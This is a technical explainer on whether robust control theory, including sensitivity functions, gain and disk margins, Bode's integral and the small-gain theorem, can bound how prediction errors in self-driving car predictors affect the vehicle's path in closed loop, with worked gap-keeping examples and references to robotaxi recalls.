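# Can robust control theory bound the effect of prediction errors on a learned planner in closed loop?

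## How predictor, planner and vehicle form a feedback loop

In most self-driving cars, a learned model called the predictor forecasts the paths of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians over the next few seconds. The planner then works out a path that keeps the car itself, called the ego vehicle, clear of them. The car drives a fraction of a second of that path, and both components run again on the changed scene. A wrong forecast changes where the car goes, which changes what the predictor receives next. Over many cycles, the effect of the error can fade or build up. Robots that move among people have the same structure.

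Robust control theory is the mathematics of feedback loops in which some part is known only approximately. If engineers can bound the error in that part, they can sometimes prove a bound on how far the whole system strays. This is hard to do with a learned predictor, because it can have tens of millions of parameters and nobody can specify in advance how wrong it will be.

Wrong forecasts have caused crashes. On April 8, 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Nobody was hurt. Zoox recalled the software on 270 vehicles and blamed an "inaccurately confident prediction" in its filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025). At speeds above 40 mph, when another car moved slowly out of a driveway toward the robotaxi's lane and then stopped, the software could predict that the car would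 keep going and plan a path on that basis, leaving too little time to avoid a collision.

Zoox's public statement adds what the robotaxi did. As Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash* quotes it, the robotaxi slowed down and steered to the right, and the other car came to a full stop, "fully yielding", in the shoulder lane. Steering right makes sense if the car is about to pull out and leave a gap behind it. With the car standing still, the same manoeuvre presumably brought the robotaxi closer. (The company's two accounts don't quite agree: the statement has the other car "quickly approaching", while the filing describes a car that encroaches "incrementally".)

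An earlier recall followed crashes in Phoenix on December 11, 2023, when two Waymo robotaxis hit the same pickup truck several minutes apart while another vehicle was towing it backwards at an angle. Waymo recalled the software on 444 vehicles and wrote in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), that the system "may have incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle". Two cars making the same mistake in the same situation points to a systematic error, which doesn't average out over repeated cycles the way random noise can. By contrast, when the robotaxi developer Avride issued a recall in August 2026, it attributed the problem to "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence" and did not mention a wrong forecast in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026).

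Neither Zoox nor Waymo reported how many metres the forecast was off or for how many cycles, which are the two numbers a control theorist would ask for.

### One planning cycle

*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) describes a test system that covers the whole cycle. Ten times a second, its predictor receives the last second of tracks (position, speed and heading) for an agent and its closest neighbours, plus a map of the lane centrelines, road edges, crosswalks and traffic lights within 100 m. The ego vehicle's own track is often among the inputs, and *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) includes it explicitly.

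For each agent, the learned predictors that Bouzidi and colleagues tested return up to six possible paths over the next six seconds, with a probability for each path and a spread around each point on it. A car nearing a junction might get one path straight ahead at 70% and another turning left at 30%.

The planner then solves an optimisation problem to find the path that makes good progress and gives a smooth ride while respecting the car's physical limits and keeping away from the forecast paths. Planners differ in how much of the forecast they use. The simpler of the two in *Closing the Loop* uses only the most probable path of each agent. The other prepares separate contingency plans for different forecast paths, but these plans must all start with the same few moves, so that the car can delay choosing between them until the situation is clearer.

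A tracking controller turns the chosen path into steering and acceleration. A tenth of a second later, the predictor makes a new forecast from new observations, and the planner replaces the rest of its six-second plan with a new one. Planning over a finite horizon, applying only the first action and solving again is called model predictive control (MPC). One of Bouzidi and colleagues' test scenes lasts 15 seconds, or about 150 iterations of the loop.

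Frequent replanning is the main reason to hope that forecast errors stay harmless, since the car acts on a bad forecast for only a tenth of a second before a new one replaces it. The error can still carry over, because the new forecast starts from the position the car reached while acting on the bad one.

### How the ego vehicle's motion comes back

Even if every other road user followed a fixed script and ignored the ego vehicle, there would still be feedback, because the ego vehicle's track is part of the predictor's input. We call this input feedback. For example, if the ego vehicle drifts 30 cm toward the next lane, the forecast for a car in that lane can change. Human drivers often slow down when someone edges over, so a predictor trained on human traffic may forecast that the other car will slow down. The planner may then move the ego vehicle toward a gap that never opens.

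Input feedback gets worse when the drift carries the car somewhere human drivers rarely go. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (Yadav and Meisen, 2026) describes this effect in a network that forecasts the ego vehicle's own path, which the car then drives. Small errors move the car into states that the training data do not cover, a mismatch called covariate shift, and the network makes larger errors there. Recordings of competent driving contain few examples of recovery from a mistake, so Yadav and Meisen generate them during training by letting the network drive on its own output for two seconds at a time and teaching it to steer back to the recorded path.

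The other kind of feedback, which this report calls reaction feedback, comes from how people respond to the car. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) describes how the predictor influences the ego vehicle's behaviour, which influences the surrounding vehicles, whose behaviour the predictor has to forecast. In this case, the neighbour actually slows down when the car drifts over. The Las Vegas crash may be an example. If the other driver stopped because of the robotaxi, as Zoox's word "yielding" implies, then the robotaxi's approach helped make its own forecast wrong.

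Experimenters can remove reaction feedback by replaying the recorded movements of all other agents regardless of what the ego vehicle does. Bouzidi and colleagues do this so that differences between runs come only from the predictor and the planner. Yadav and Meisen do the same in testing, although they train with reactive traffic. Input feedback remains whenever the car moves under its own plan and the predictor receives new observations.

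Some newer systems add a loop inside the computer. Their predictor takes the ego vehicle's intended path as an input, so the planner and the predictor each depend on the other's output. Mustafa and colleagues call this a "circular dependency" and deal with it by sampling many candidate plans and forecasting the traffic's response to each.

### What average displacement error leaves out

Researchers usually grade predictors on recorded traffic, a practice known as open-loop evaluation. The standard score is average displacement error (ADE), which *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) defines as

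$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t - y_t\rVert$$

where $\hat y_t$ is the forecast position at time step $t$, $y_t$ is the recorded one and $T$ is the number of steps. For predictors that return several paths, benchmarks mostly use minADE, which scores only the path closest to the truth. A predictor can therefore do well with one good path out of six even if it gives that path a tiny probability.

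ADE is a good measure of accuracy on a recording, but it cannot capture input feedback or reaction feedback. As Bouzidi and colleagues point out, the benchmarks require one forecast per agent and scene. Input feedback is therefore missing, because no forecast affects the input to the next. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) concludes that such tests "cannot observe compounding error". Reaction feedback is missing because the other agents' futures are recorded and stay the same whatever the ego vehicle might have done.

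ADE also doesn't measure how much a forecast changes when the input changes slightly, because it only compares each forecast with the truth. This omission matters more for control theory, since the loop's behaviour depends on that change. Suppose two scenes differ only in that the ego vehicle is 5 cm further left in one, and the neighbour moves identically in both. If the forecast is 0.5 m too far left in one scene and 0.5 m too far right in the other, the predictor has a respectable ADE of 0.5 m. But its forecast has moved 1 m in response to a 5 cm change, a ratio of 20.

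A less accurate predictor can also produce steadier forecasts. Bouzidi and colleagues tested a crude rule that assumes every agent keeps its current speed and heading. In their simulations, its average error was 2.93 m, against 0.87 m for Wayformer, a learned predictor with 15 million parameters. But relative to the agent's speed, the endpoints of the rule's forecasts moved only about a third as much from one cycle to the next as Wayformer's did.

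Wayformer's error depends heavily on where it is measured. It was 0.50 m on recordings from the datasets it trained on, 0.57 m on recordings from a new dataset, and 0.87 m in the simulated drives. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the increase in simulation mainly to the scenes, which they picked for difficult interactions, and suggest that feedback from the planner may add to it. Separating the two effects would require measuring Wayformer's open-loop error on those same scenes.

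How much the two feedbacks matter depends on the road. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) notes that simple error measures are often sufficient where there is little interaction, as on highways. This fits, since both feedbacks are weak when cars hold their lanes and keep their distance, but not in merges, unprotected turns and driveways.

### Signal size, gain and deviation

Analyzing the loop precisely requires a way to measure errors that last for many cycles. Control theory treats any quantity that varies over time as a signal and measures its size in one of two common ways. The peak is the largest value the signal reaches, and the energy measure is the square root of the sum of its squared values. A forecast error of 0.3 m that lasts four cycles has a peak of 0.3 and an energy measure of $\sqrt{4 \times 0.3^2} = 0.6$. If it lasts 100 cycles, the peak is still 0.3 but the energy measure is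 3. Collisions depend on the peak, because a single moment of contact is a collision. Much of classical robust control uses the energy measure, so its results often have to be converted into bounds on the peak before they are useful for driving.

The gain of a component is the largest ratio of output size to input size. For example, the gain is 0.5 if a 0.2 m input produces at most a 0.1 m output and other inputs scale the same way. Incremental gain is the largest ratio of the difference between two outputs to the difference between the inputs that produced them. The two gains are equal for simple proportional components but can differ greatly for planners. A planner might ignore a neighbour forecast to intrude less than 1 m into the lane, and move over by 0.5 m once the forecast intrusion reaches 1 m. Its gain is 0.5. But forecasts of 0.99 m and 1.01 m lead to plans 0.5 m apart, a ratio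 of 25, and the ratio grows without limit as the two forecasts approach 1 m from either side, so the incremental gain is infinite.

A loop is stable if bounded disturbances produce bounded responses. Suppose something knocks the car 1 cm off its path at the start of a 15-second scene, which lasts 150 cycles. If the offset shrinks by 5% per cycle, it is far below a millimetre by the end. If it grows by 5% per cycle, it would reach 15 m, though the car would reach its steering and braking limits first.

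Closed-loop deviation is the distance, at the same instant, between the car's position with a perturbed predictor and its position with the unperturbed one, from the same start. If the car passes a parked van with 0.9 m to spare instead of 1.2 m, and the positions never differ by more than that 0.3 m, the peak deviation is 0.3 m. A car that follows the same line one second late at 10 m/s has deviated by 10 m, and at a junction that delay may be what matters. Deviation differs from the distance to the recorded human drive, which some closed-loop tests report as ADE. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) cautions that ADE in that setting measures similarity to human behaviour and no longer measures prediction accuracy.

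### The question in exact form

Let $p_k$ be the ego vehicle's position at cycle $k$ with the original predictor, and $\tilde p_k$ its position when something adds a shift $\delta_k$ to each forecast. Is there a number $B(d)$, computable before the drive, such that

$$\max_k \lVert \tilde p_k - p_k\rVert \le B(d) \quad\text{whenever}\quad \lVert\delta_k\rVert \le d \ \text{ for every } k\,?$$

The limit $d$ applies only to the added shift. Once the two runs separate, the predictor receives different inputs in each, which pushes the forecasts further apart. Any valid $B(d)$ has to account for both effects.

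A bound can be correct but too loose to be useful. For example, two cars that leave the same spot and never exceed 15 m/s cannot be more than 450 m apart after 15 seconds, whatever their predictors output. A useful bound has to be smaller than the car's clearance, which in city traffic is often under a metre.

The perturbation also needs a measure that reflects changes in probability. Suppose a predictor assigns probabilities of 51% and 49% to two very different paths, and a small change reverses their order. A measure based only on path positions gives $d = 0$ because neither path has moved, but a planner that uses only the most probable path now plans around the other one.

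The size of $d$ may also be large. If a car is forecast to pull out at 3 m/s but stays still, it is 18 m from its forecast position after six seconds. Mistakes about another driver's intentions, like the one in Las Vegas, are on this scale, so a bound that holds only for shifts of a few centimetres would not cover them.

Even a tight bound limits only the car's distance from a reference path, so that path must itself be safe. A natural reference is the path the car would drive with perfect forecasts, which makes $\delta_k$ the actual forecast error. This reference is easy to set up with replayed traffic, but it does not guarantee safety. The simpler planner in Bouzidi and colleagues' tests still collided in 12% of scenes when given the recorded future as its forecast. When people react to the car, a perfect forecast is harder to define, because what they will do depends on the plan the car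 makes from that forecast.

Computing $B(d)$ requires a gain for each link in the loop: how far the plan moves when the forecast changes, how far the car moves when the plan changes, and how far the next forecast moves when the car moves, directly and through other people's reactions. The small-gain condition, the best-known test of this kind, requires the product of these gains to be below one.

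## What gain margins and sensitivity functions say about a perturbed predictor

The question is easiest to answer when every part of the loop is treated as linear. Doubling the input to a linear component doubles its output, and its response to two combined inputs is the sum of its responses to each. Predictors and planners aren't linear in general, but they can come close for small changes around a steady situation, such as following another car at constant speed. In that situation, classical control theory gives exact answers, including a formula for $B(d)$.

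### A planner that keeps a gap

Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car and the planner tries to hold a set gap. Let $x(k)$ be the gap error at step $k$, meaning the actual gap minus the desired one, in metres. The other car drives at a steady speed, so $x(k)$ also measures how far the ego vehicle is from where it should be. At each step the predictor forecasts the gap error and the planner corrects half of it. Sensing, forecasting and planning take time, so each correction uses a forecast that is one step old:

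$$x(k+1) = x(k) - 0.5\,[\,g\,x(k-1) + d(k-1)\,]$$

Here $g$ is the predictor's gain. It is 1 if the forecast follows the true gap error and 1.2 if the forecast exaggerates it by 20%. Any other forecast error goes into $d$.

A step in this example must be longer than the 100 ms planning cycle of Bouzidi and colleagues' test system, because removing half of a 1 m error in 100 ms would take a relative speed of 5 m/s. A step of half a second is more realistic.

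With $g = 1$ and no other error, a car that starts 1 m off has gap errors of 1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.125, 0 and so on. It overshoots a little and settles. With $g = 2$ the errors are 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, and the car swings back and forth forever. Above 2 the swings grow. If the planner could act on the current forecast, each step would multiply the gap error by $1 - 0.5g$ and the loop would stay stable up to $g = 4$, so one step of delay halves the limit on exaggeration for a stable loop.

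### How a forecast error becomes vehicle motion

Engineers usually analyse such loops one frequency at a time. Any signal is a sum of sine waves, and a linear loop whose behaviour doesn't change over time returns each wave at the same frequency, only scaled and shifted in time. At each frequency, the loop transfer function $L$ is a complex number whose size gives the scaling and whose angle gives the shift after one trip around the loop.

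Let $w$ be the gap error that the other car's movements would cause if the ego vehicle never responded, and let $y$ be the actual gap error. The predictor reports $y + d$, and the planner and vehicle turn this into a correction of $L(y+d)$. Therefore

$$y = w - L(y+d), \qquad\text{so}\qquad y = \underbrace{\frac{1}{1+L}}_{S}\,w \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{L}{1+L}}_{T}\,d$$

$S$ is the sensitivity function, and it gives the share of a real disturbance, such as the other car braking, that remains after the ego vehicle has responded. $T$ is the complementary sensitivity function. It carries forecast error to vehicle motion. (This assumes that the unperturbed predictor reports the gap correctly. If it had a gain of its own, the factor on $d$ would be $T$ divided by that gain.)

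The functions $S$ and $T$ add up to 1, so they can't both be small at the same frequency. A planner that holds its gap well against slow disturbances has $S$ near 0 and $T$ near 1, so the ego vehicle copies slow forecast errors almost in full. Replanning clears the effect of an error once the error ends, but if the predictor always places the other car 30 cm too close, the ego vehicle will stay 30 cm too far back however often the planner replans.

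For the gap example, let $z$ stand for moving a signal forward by one step. Then

$$L = \frac{0.5}{z(z-1)}, \qquad S = \frac{z^2 - z}{z^2 - z + 0.5}, \qquad T = \frac{0.5}{z^2 - z + 0.5}$$

and setting $z = e^{j\omega}$ gives the values at frequency $\omega$. $S$ peaks at about 2.20, for disturbances that repeat roughly every 7 steps. $T$ peaks at about 1.41, for forecast errors that repeat roughly every 9 steps, or 4.3 seconds with half-second steps. If the error flips sign at every step, $T$ is only 0.2. So this loop filters out most rapid jitter in the forecast but amplifies a slow wobble by 41%.

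### How much error the loop tolerates

The gain margin is the range of factors $g$ that can multiply $L$ before the loop becomes unstable. The loop reaches the boundary when $gL = -1$ at some frequency. At that boundary, the correction is as large as the error that caused it but arrives half a cycle late, so it pushes the car the wrong way. In the gap example, $L = -0.5$ for a wave that repeats every six steps. Doubling $L$ gives $-1$, so the car swings with a six-step cycle at $g = 2$.

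The phase margin is the extra shift, as an angle, that the loop can tolerate with its gain unchanged. Dividing it by the frequency at which $L$ has size one gives the delay margin. For the gap example, the phase margin is about 47° and the delay margin is 1.6 steps, or 0.8 seconds, so the loop stays stable with one extra step of delay but not with two.

The peak of $S$ gives a quick lower bound on both margins. Since $S = 1/(1+L)$, a large $S$ means that $L$ passes close to $-1$. If the peak is $M$, the distance from $L$ to $-1$ is never less than $1/M$. At the frequency that sets an upper gain margin of $k$, $L$ equals $-1/k$, which lies at a distance $1 - 1/k$ from $-1$. Therefore

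$$1 - \frac{1}{k} \ge \frac{1}{M}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k \ge \frac{M}{M-1}$$

For the gap example, this guarantees a gain margin of at least 1.84, a little below the true value of 2. The guaranteed phase margin is $2\arcsin(1/2M)$, or 26°, well below the true 47°. The NASA engineer Jared Grauer gives both formulas in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* and points out that good gain and phase margins put no limit on $M$.

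Gain and delay margins do not bound the combined effect of gain and delay errors, because each margin allows for only one of them. A predictor that exaggerates and also runs late introduces both. In the gap example, the loop is stable with a gain of 1.3 or with one extra step of delay, but unstable with both, because the extra step lowers the gain limit from 2 to 1.24.

Disk margins deal with this problem. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, multiply $L$ by a complex factor $f$ that can change its gain and phase together:

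$$f = \frac{1 + \frac{1-\sigma}{2}\,\delta}{1 - \frac{1+\sigma}{2}\,\delta}, \qquad |\delta| < \alpha$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the disk, and the skew $\sigma$ sets whether it allows more room for gain increases or decreases. The largest $\alpha$ for which the loop stays stable is

$$\alpha_{\max} = \frac{1}{\max_\omega \left| S + \frac{\sigma-1}{2}\right|}$$

With $\sigma = 0$, the gain may rise or fall by the same factor. In the gap example, $\alpha_{\max} \approx 0.57$, so the disk covers gains from 0.56 to 1.80 with no phase shift, phase shifts up to 32° with no change in gain, and combinations such as a gain of 1.25 with up to 29° of shift. These limits are tighter than the separate gain and phase margins because they hold for simultaneous changes.

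A loop that tolerates large gain or phase errors separately can become unstable when smaller ones occur together. In one example from Seiler and colleagues, the loop tolerates a gain increase by a factor of 3.6 alone or a phase shift of 29° alone, but a gain increase of about 23% combined with a phase shift of about 23° makes it unstable. They warn that this problem is more likely when a computer optimises a flexible controller, because the optimiser can improve both classical margins while making the loop less robust to combined errors. The same should apply to a planner tuned automatically against separate tests for gain and delay.

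### From frequencies to metres

Margins describe when the loop becomes unstable, but not how far the car moves, which is what a passenger cares about. A forecast error of 1 m that lasts a single step moves the ego vehicle by 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 m over four successive steps, then by 0.125, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0 m in the opposite direction. Each later group of four is a quarter the size of the one before it, and the direction keeps alternating.

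Since the loop is linear, its response to a long series of errors is the sum of its responses to each one. The worst series lines up all the signs so that nothing cancels, which gives

$$1.25\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \dots\right) = \tfrac{5}{3}$$

This is the peak-to-peak gain from $d$ to $x$. Forecast errors of at most 0.3 m can therefore move the vehicle at most 0.5 m, and in general $B(d) = \tfrac{5}{3}d$. The bound covers every pattern of errors within the limit, including systematic ones. The worst pattern flips sign every four steps, while a constant error of 0.3 m moves the vehicle exactly 0.3 m.

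The bound gets worse long before the loop becomes unstable. At $g = 1.5$ the loop is still stable, but the peak-to-peak gain is about 3.1, so the same 0.3 m errors can move the car by more than 0.9 m, which is enough to cause a collision in a narrow street.

### Bode's integral

Could a better planner make $S$ small at every frequency? Bode's sensitivity integral shows that it can't. For loops that run in discrete steps, Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode’s Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, prove that

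$$\int_0^{2\pi} \ln|S(e^{j\omega})|\,d\omega = 2\pi \sum_i \ln|p_i|$$

where the $p_i$ are the unstable poles of $L$, the growth factors of any behaviour that would run away without feedback. The gap example has none, because an uncorrected gap error just stays the same, so its integral is zero. The logarithm is negative where the loop reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, and the two areas have to cancel. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, since pushing down in one place raises the surface somewhere else.

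The gap loop reduces disturbances with periods longer than about 15 steps or shorter than about 3 steps, and amplifies those in between. A planner that reduced the slow disturbances more would have to amplify others more.

Forecast errors travel through $T$, which obeys a different rule. Emami-Naeini and de Roover show that for a loop like this one the integral of $\ln|T|$ is $2\pi \ln K$, where $K$ is the fraction of the gap error that the planner corrects per step. Smaller corrections therefore reduce the effect of forecast errors overall, though a constant error still passes in full. Changing the planner or removing the delay in the gap example gives these results:

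| Correction per step | Delay | Unstable from | Peak of $S$ | Peak of $T$ | Most that 0.3 m errors can move the car | Reduces slow disturbances longer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | One step | $g = 2$ | 2.20 | 1.41 | 0.5 m | 15 steps |
| A quarter | One step | $g = 4$ | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.3 m | 21 steps |
| Half | None | $g = 4$ | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.3 m | 9 steps |

The gentler planner no longer amplifies forecast errors, but it responds less well when the other car actually changes speed. Removing the delay improves both, so a faster predictor can improve the loop more than a slightly more accurate one.

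### Margins in aviation

Aircraft designers have used fixed margin requirements for decades. According to Grauer, flight control typically requires ±6 dB of gain margin, so the gain can double or halve, and ±45° of phase margin. For airliners, the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024) recommends at least 6 dB of gain margin and, separately, at least ±60° of phase margin in any single feedback loop, at speeds up to the design dive speed. These margins are meant to stop automatic controls from exciting vibrations in the airframe. The document is guidance, and manufacturers may justify other criteria.

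The gap example would narrowly pass the typical requirement and would fail the 60° one. This comparison is rough because the FAA's figure is for structural vibration. Both requirements also treat gain and phase separately, so they don't cover combined gain and phase errors, as disk margins do.

Some aircraft can't comfortably meet the usual numbers. The X-29, an experimental jet with forward-swept wings, was so unstable without its flight computer that its designers needed relief from the requirements. Grauer quotes the control theorist Gunter Stein, who recalled that the design teams "argued for years" about who was doing something wrong, when a short calculation with Bode's integral would have shown that the margins were barely achievable. An unstable aircraft makes the right-hand side of the integral positive, so the controller has to amplify more than it reduces. (Grauer also found Stein's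 shortcut too imprecise to set actual limits, and prefers direct analysis of detailed models.)

Seiler and colleagues note that the usual margins, including the factor of two (6 dB) in gain, are sufficient only at frequencies where the design model is fairly accurate. They illustrate this with measurements from many hard disk drives, which agree with a simple model at low frequencies but scatter widely at high ones. Applying the 6 dB rule to a self-driving car would require similar measurements of its predictor.

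### Which predictor faults fit the model

A gain error describes steady under-prediction of speed fairly well. If a predictor reports every speed at 80% of its true value, changes in the forecast are 20% too small, which the gap example represents as $g = 0.8$, far from the stability limit. The forecast position is also too short. If the other car drives at 10 m/s and the planner looks one second ahead, the shortfall is a constant $d$ of 2 m, and the ego vehicle settles 2.5 m too far back. Over-predicting by 20% would leave it 1.7 m too close, even though the loop would still be stable.

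*DriveOddsBench* (2026) found consistent errors of this sort in AI models that generate video of how a drive might continue. Some models moved the ego vehicle too far and others too little, and five reached their full offset within 0.8 seconds, which means their initial speed was wrong. These errors are in the ego vehicle's motion, so they don't show how often predictors make the same mistake about other cars.

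Latency fits margin analysis best. A loop with a delay margin should tolerate small delays and fail abruptly at larger ones, and *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found this pattern in simulation. With up to 100 ms of added delay, the driving networks completed at least 91% of routes. At 200 ms they completed at most 8%, and between 83% and 100% of runs ended in a collision. The experiment delayed the entire driving network, but the loop responds the same way to a delay from the predictor alone.

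In *SWIFT* (2026), the driving score on the Bench2Drive simulator benchmark fell to 50 with a 500 ms delay and to 11 with a 1,000 ms delay. The system also made decisions less often as the delay grew in that test, so latency was not the only cause. Delays this long also occur outside simulation. In one field test in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), the median age of the camera image behind the current plan was 2.26 seconds. The gap example becomes unstable when its forecasts are about 1.3 seconds old.

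No value of $g$ and no delay can describe a change in predicted intent, such as when the predictor starts to predict that the other car will brake and the forecast gap error jumps from 0 to 3 m. We can still treat the jump as a $d$ of 3 m. The bound is then 5 m, which is correct if the rest of the loop is linear but of no use in traffic.

Some forecasts lag in a way that a single delay margin would not describe. In *LightEMMA* (2025), vision-language models, which take in images and text, forecast the car's own path. Just after the car had finished a right turn, the models often predicted another strong right turn, then switched to a straight path shortly afterwards. This lag shows up after turns because the models rely too heavily on recent actions.

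### Operating points and changing predictors

The analysis also assumes that the car stays near one operating point, such as following at a steady speed. Merging is a different point with different gains. Aircraft engineers handle this by repeating the analysis at many points. For the X-59, a supersonic research aircraft, they computed linear models at 1,303 points covering different speeds, altitudes, weights, and flap and landing gear settings. A traffic scene has many more dimensions, including the position and speed of every road user and the shape of the road, so no comparable grid could cover it. Even a loop that is stable at every grid point can become unstable when it moves quickly between points.

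The predictor must also respond in the same way at every moment, so a margin for constant delay doesn't cover a delay that keeps changing. Variation in the predictor's computing time alone can break this assumption. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) found that UniAD, a well-known driving network, usually ran at one speed but was occasionally much slower, and that both average speed and steadiness from frame to frame affected driving.

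Researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. *State-Compensation-Linearization-Based Stability Margin Analysis for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2024) obtains gain and delay margins for some nonlinear systems by feeding in sine waves across a range of frequencies and measuring the response. Engineers could test a predictor similarly by making the ego vehicle weave gently in simulation and recording how the forecasts for other cars change.

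*Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) extends disk margins to errors that are nonlinear or change over time, as long as their energy gain stays below a set limit. In the gap example, that limit is 1 divided by the peak of $T$, or 0.71, so $g$ could vary from step to step between 0.29 and 1.71 without making the loop unstable. This suits a learned predictor much better, because its response depends on the scene. The extension relies on the small-gain theorem, which can also handle an error that grows as the car moves away from its intended path.

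## The small-gain theorem and the deviation bound it gives

In the gap example, the bound $B(d) = \tfrac{5}{3}d$ holds only if the forecast error stays within $d$ wherever the car goes. With a learned predictor, covariate shift usually makes the error grow as the car moves into unfamiliar situations. The small-gain theorem gives a bound for this case if engineers know how quickly the error grows.

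### The theorem and its proof

Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, proved that bounded inputs to a feedback loop produce bounded responses if the loop gain is below one. The components can be nonlinear and change over time. Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011), in *Input–Output Stability*, see the strength of this kind of theory as letting engineers anticipate how a loop will behave from only rough information about its parts.

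To apply the theorem to forecast errors, split the loop in two. One part contains the planner, the vehicle and an error-free predictor. It takes in the forecast error $e$ and produces the deviation $x$. The other part is the predictor's error, which depends on the deviation. Write $|x|$ and $|e|$ for the peaks of these signals over the drive, and assume that

$$|x| \le G\,|e| \qquad\text{and}\qquad |e| \le d + s\,|x|.$$

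Substituting one into the other gives $|x| \le Gd + Gs\,|x|$. If $Gs$ is below 1, collecting the $|x|$ terms and dividing gives

$$|x| \le \frac{Gd}{1 - Gs}.$$

The last step is valid only if $|x|$ is finite, which the proof also has to show. The standard fix is to apply the argument to only the first $N$ steps, over which the peak is certainly finite. The resulting bound doesn't depend on $N$, so it holds for the whole drive.

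$G$ measures how far forecast errors can move the car when everything else works properly. The fixed part $d$ is the error that remains even in familiar situations, which here means near the desired gap. In general, "familiar" means near the training data, and engineers would need a way to measure that distance. The slope bound $s$ limits how much the error grows per metre of deviation, so $s = 0.3$ allows up to 30 cm of extra forecast error for each metre of deviation. $Gs$ is the loop gain, the largest factor by which one trip around the loop can multiply a deviation.

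In the gap example, $G = \tfrac{5}{3}$. With $d = 0.3$ m and $s = 0.3$, the loop gain is 0.5 and the bound is 1.0 m. The fixed error alone can move the car 0.5 m. That deviation can add 0.15 m to the forecast error, which can move the car another 0.25 m, and so on, for a total of $0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + \dots = 1.0$ m.

The bound rises steeply as the loop gain approaches 1. It is 1.2 m at $s = 0.35$, 3 m at $s = 0.5$ and 6 m at $s = 0.55$. At $s = 0.6$ the loop gain reaches 1 and the theorem gives no bound. A small error in measuring $s$ therefore changes the bound much more when the predictor's slope is steep. A gentler planner has a smaller $G$, which lowers the bound by reducing the numerator and increasing the denominator. If the planner corrects a quarter of the gap error per step instead of half, $G$ falls to 1, and the bound at $s = 0.6$ is 0.75 m.

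This calculation assumes the car starts at the desired gap. If it starts 1 m off, the first inequality becomes $|x| \le 1 + G|e|$, and the bound at $s = 0.3$ grows to 3 m.

It also matters where engineers split the loop. The useful split keeps an idealised predictor in the loop and treats only the real predictor's difference from it as error. If engineers instead treat the whole predictor as one component and the planner and vehicle as the other, the second component has no way to detect when the gap is right. A forecast stuck at 10 cm would make the car close the gap by 5 cm at every step, indefinitely. The second component therefore has infinite gain, and the theorem would give no bound.

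### Why the theorem is conservative

The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so a loop that fails it may still be stable. In the gap example, the theorem guarantees stability only below $s = 0.6$, but the loop remains stable under a constant scaling error up to $s = 1$, where the predicted gap error is either twice the true one or zero. Below that limit, even a scaling error that changes at every step doesn't destabilize the loop. As long as the predictor's gain stays between 0 and 2, the largest of $|x(k)|$, $|x(k-1)|$ and $|x(k) - x(k-1)|$ never increases from one step to the next, and it shrinks to zero if the gain stays at least a fixed distance from both 0 and 2.

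The theorem has to allow for much worse errors, because $|e| \le d + s|x|$ limits only the size of the error. The error can have any sign, and its size can depend on a deviation that happened many steps ago. For example, it could stay at $s$ times the largest gap error so far and flip sign every four steps, the worst pattern for this loop. Above $s = 0.6$, that error makes the swings grow without limit. Knowing more about the error raises the limit:

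| What engineers know about the growing part of the error | Loop is stable for $s$ below |
|---|---|
| It is a constant multiple of the current gap error | 1 |
| It is a multiple of the current gap error, and the multiple can change at every step | 1 |
| Its energy measure is at most $s$ times that of the gap error | 0.71 |
| Its peak is at most $s$ times the peak of the gap error | 0.6 |

The peak of $T$ again sets the energy limit. A prediction error that reproduces about 71% of the gap error from roughly 0.8 seconds earlier reaches this limit and is enough to keep the car oscillating. Such an error is easier to imagine in a real predictor.

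Although the energy version tolerates a larger $s$, it gives looser bounds in metres. A 0.3 m error that lasts for a 15-second drive (30 steps) has an energy measure of 1.6. At $s = 0.3$, the energy version limits the deviation's energy measure to 4.0. The peak deviation can't exceed its energy measure, so the car deviates by at most 4.0 m, compared with 1.0 m from the peak version. At $s = 0.6$, only the energy version gives a bound, and it is 15 m.

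So the theorem is conservative because it covers more errors than the predictor makes, and little of the conservatism comes from the algebra. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* supports this reading by proving that a modified small-gain condition is necessary as well as sufficient when the perturbation can be any nonlinear, time-varying system within a size limit.

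The bound can also be loose when the loop is well within the limit. If the predictor always exaggerates by 30% and adds the worst possible pattern of 0.3 m errors, the car deviates by at most 0.68 m, while the theorem gives a bound of 1.0 m for the same $s$ and $d$.

### Comparing two drives

The bounds so far limit deviation from a fixed target, the desired gap, but the original question is how much a drive with a perturbed predictor differs from one with the unperturbed predictor. We can learn almost nothing about the perturbation's effect from the ordinary theorem. If it keeps each drive within 1.0 m of the target, the two are never more than 2.0 m apart, and that limit stays at 2.0 m even if the perturbation is a millimetre.

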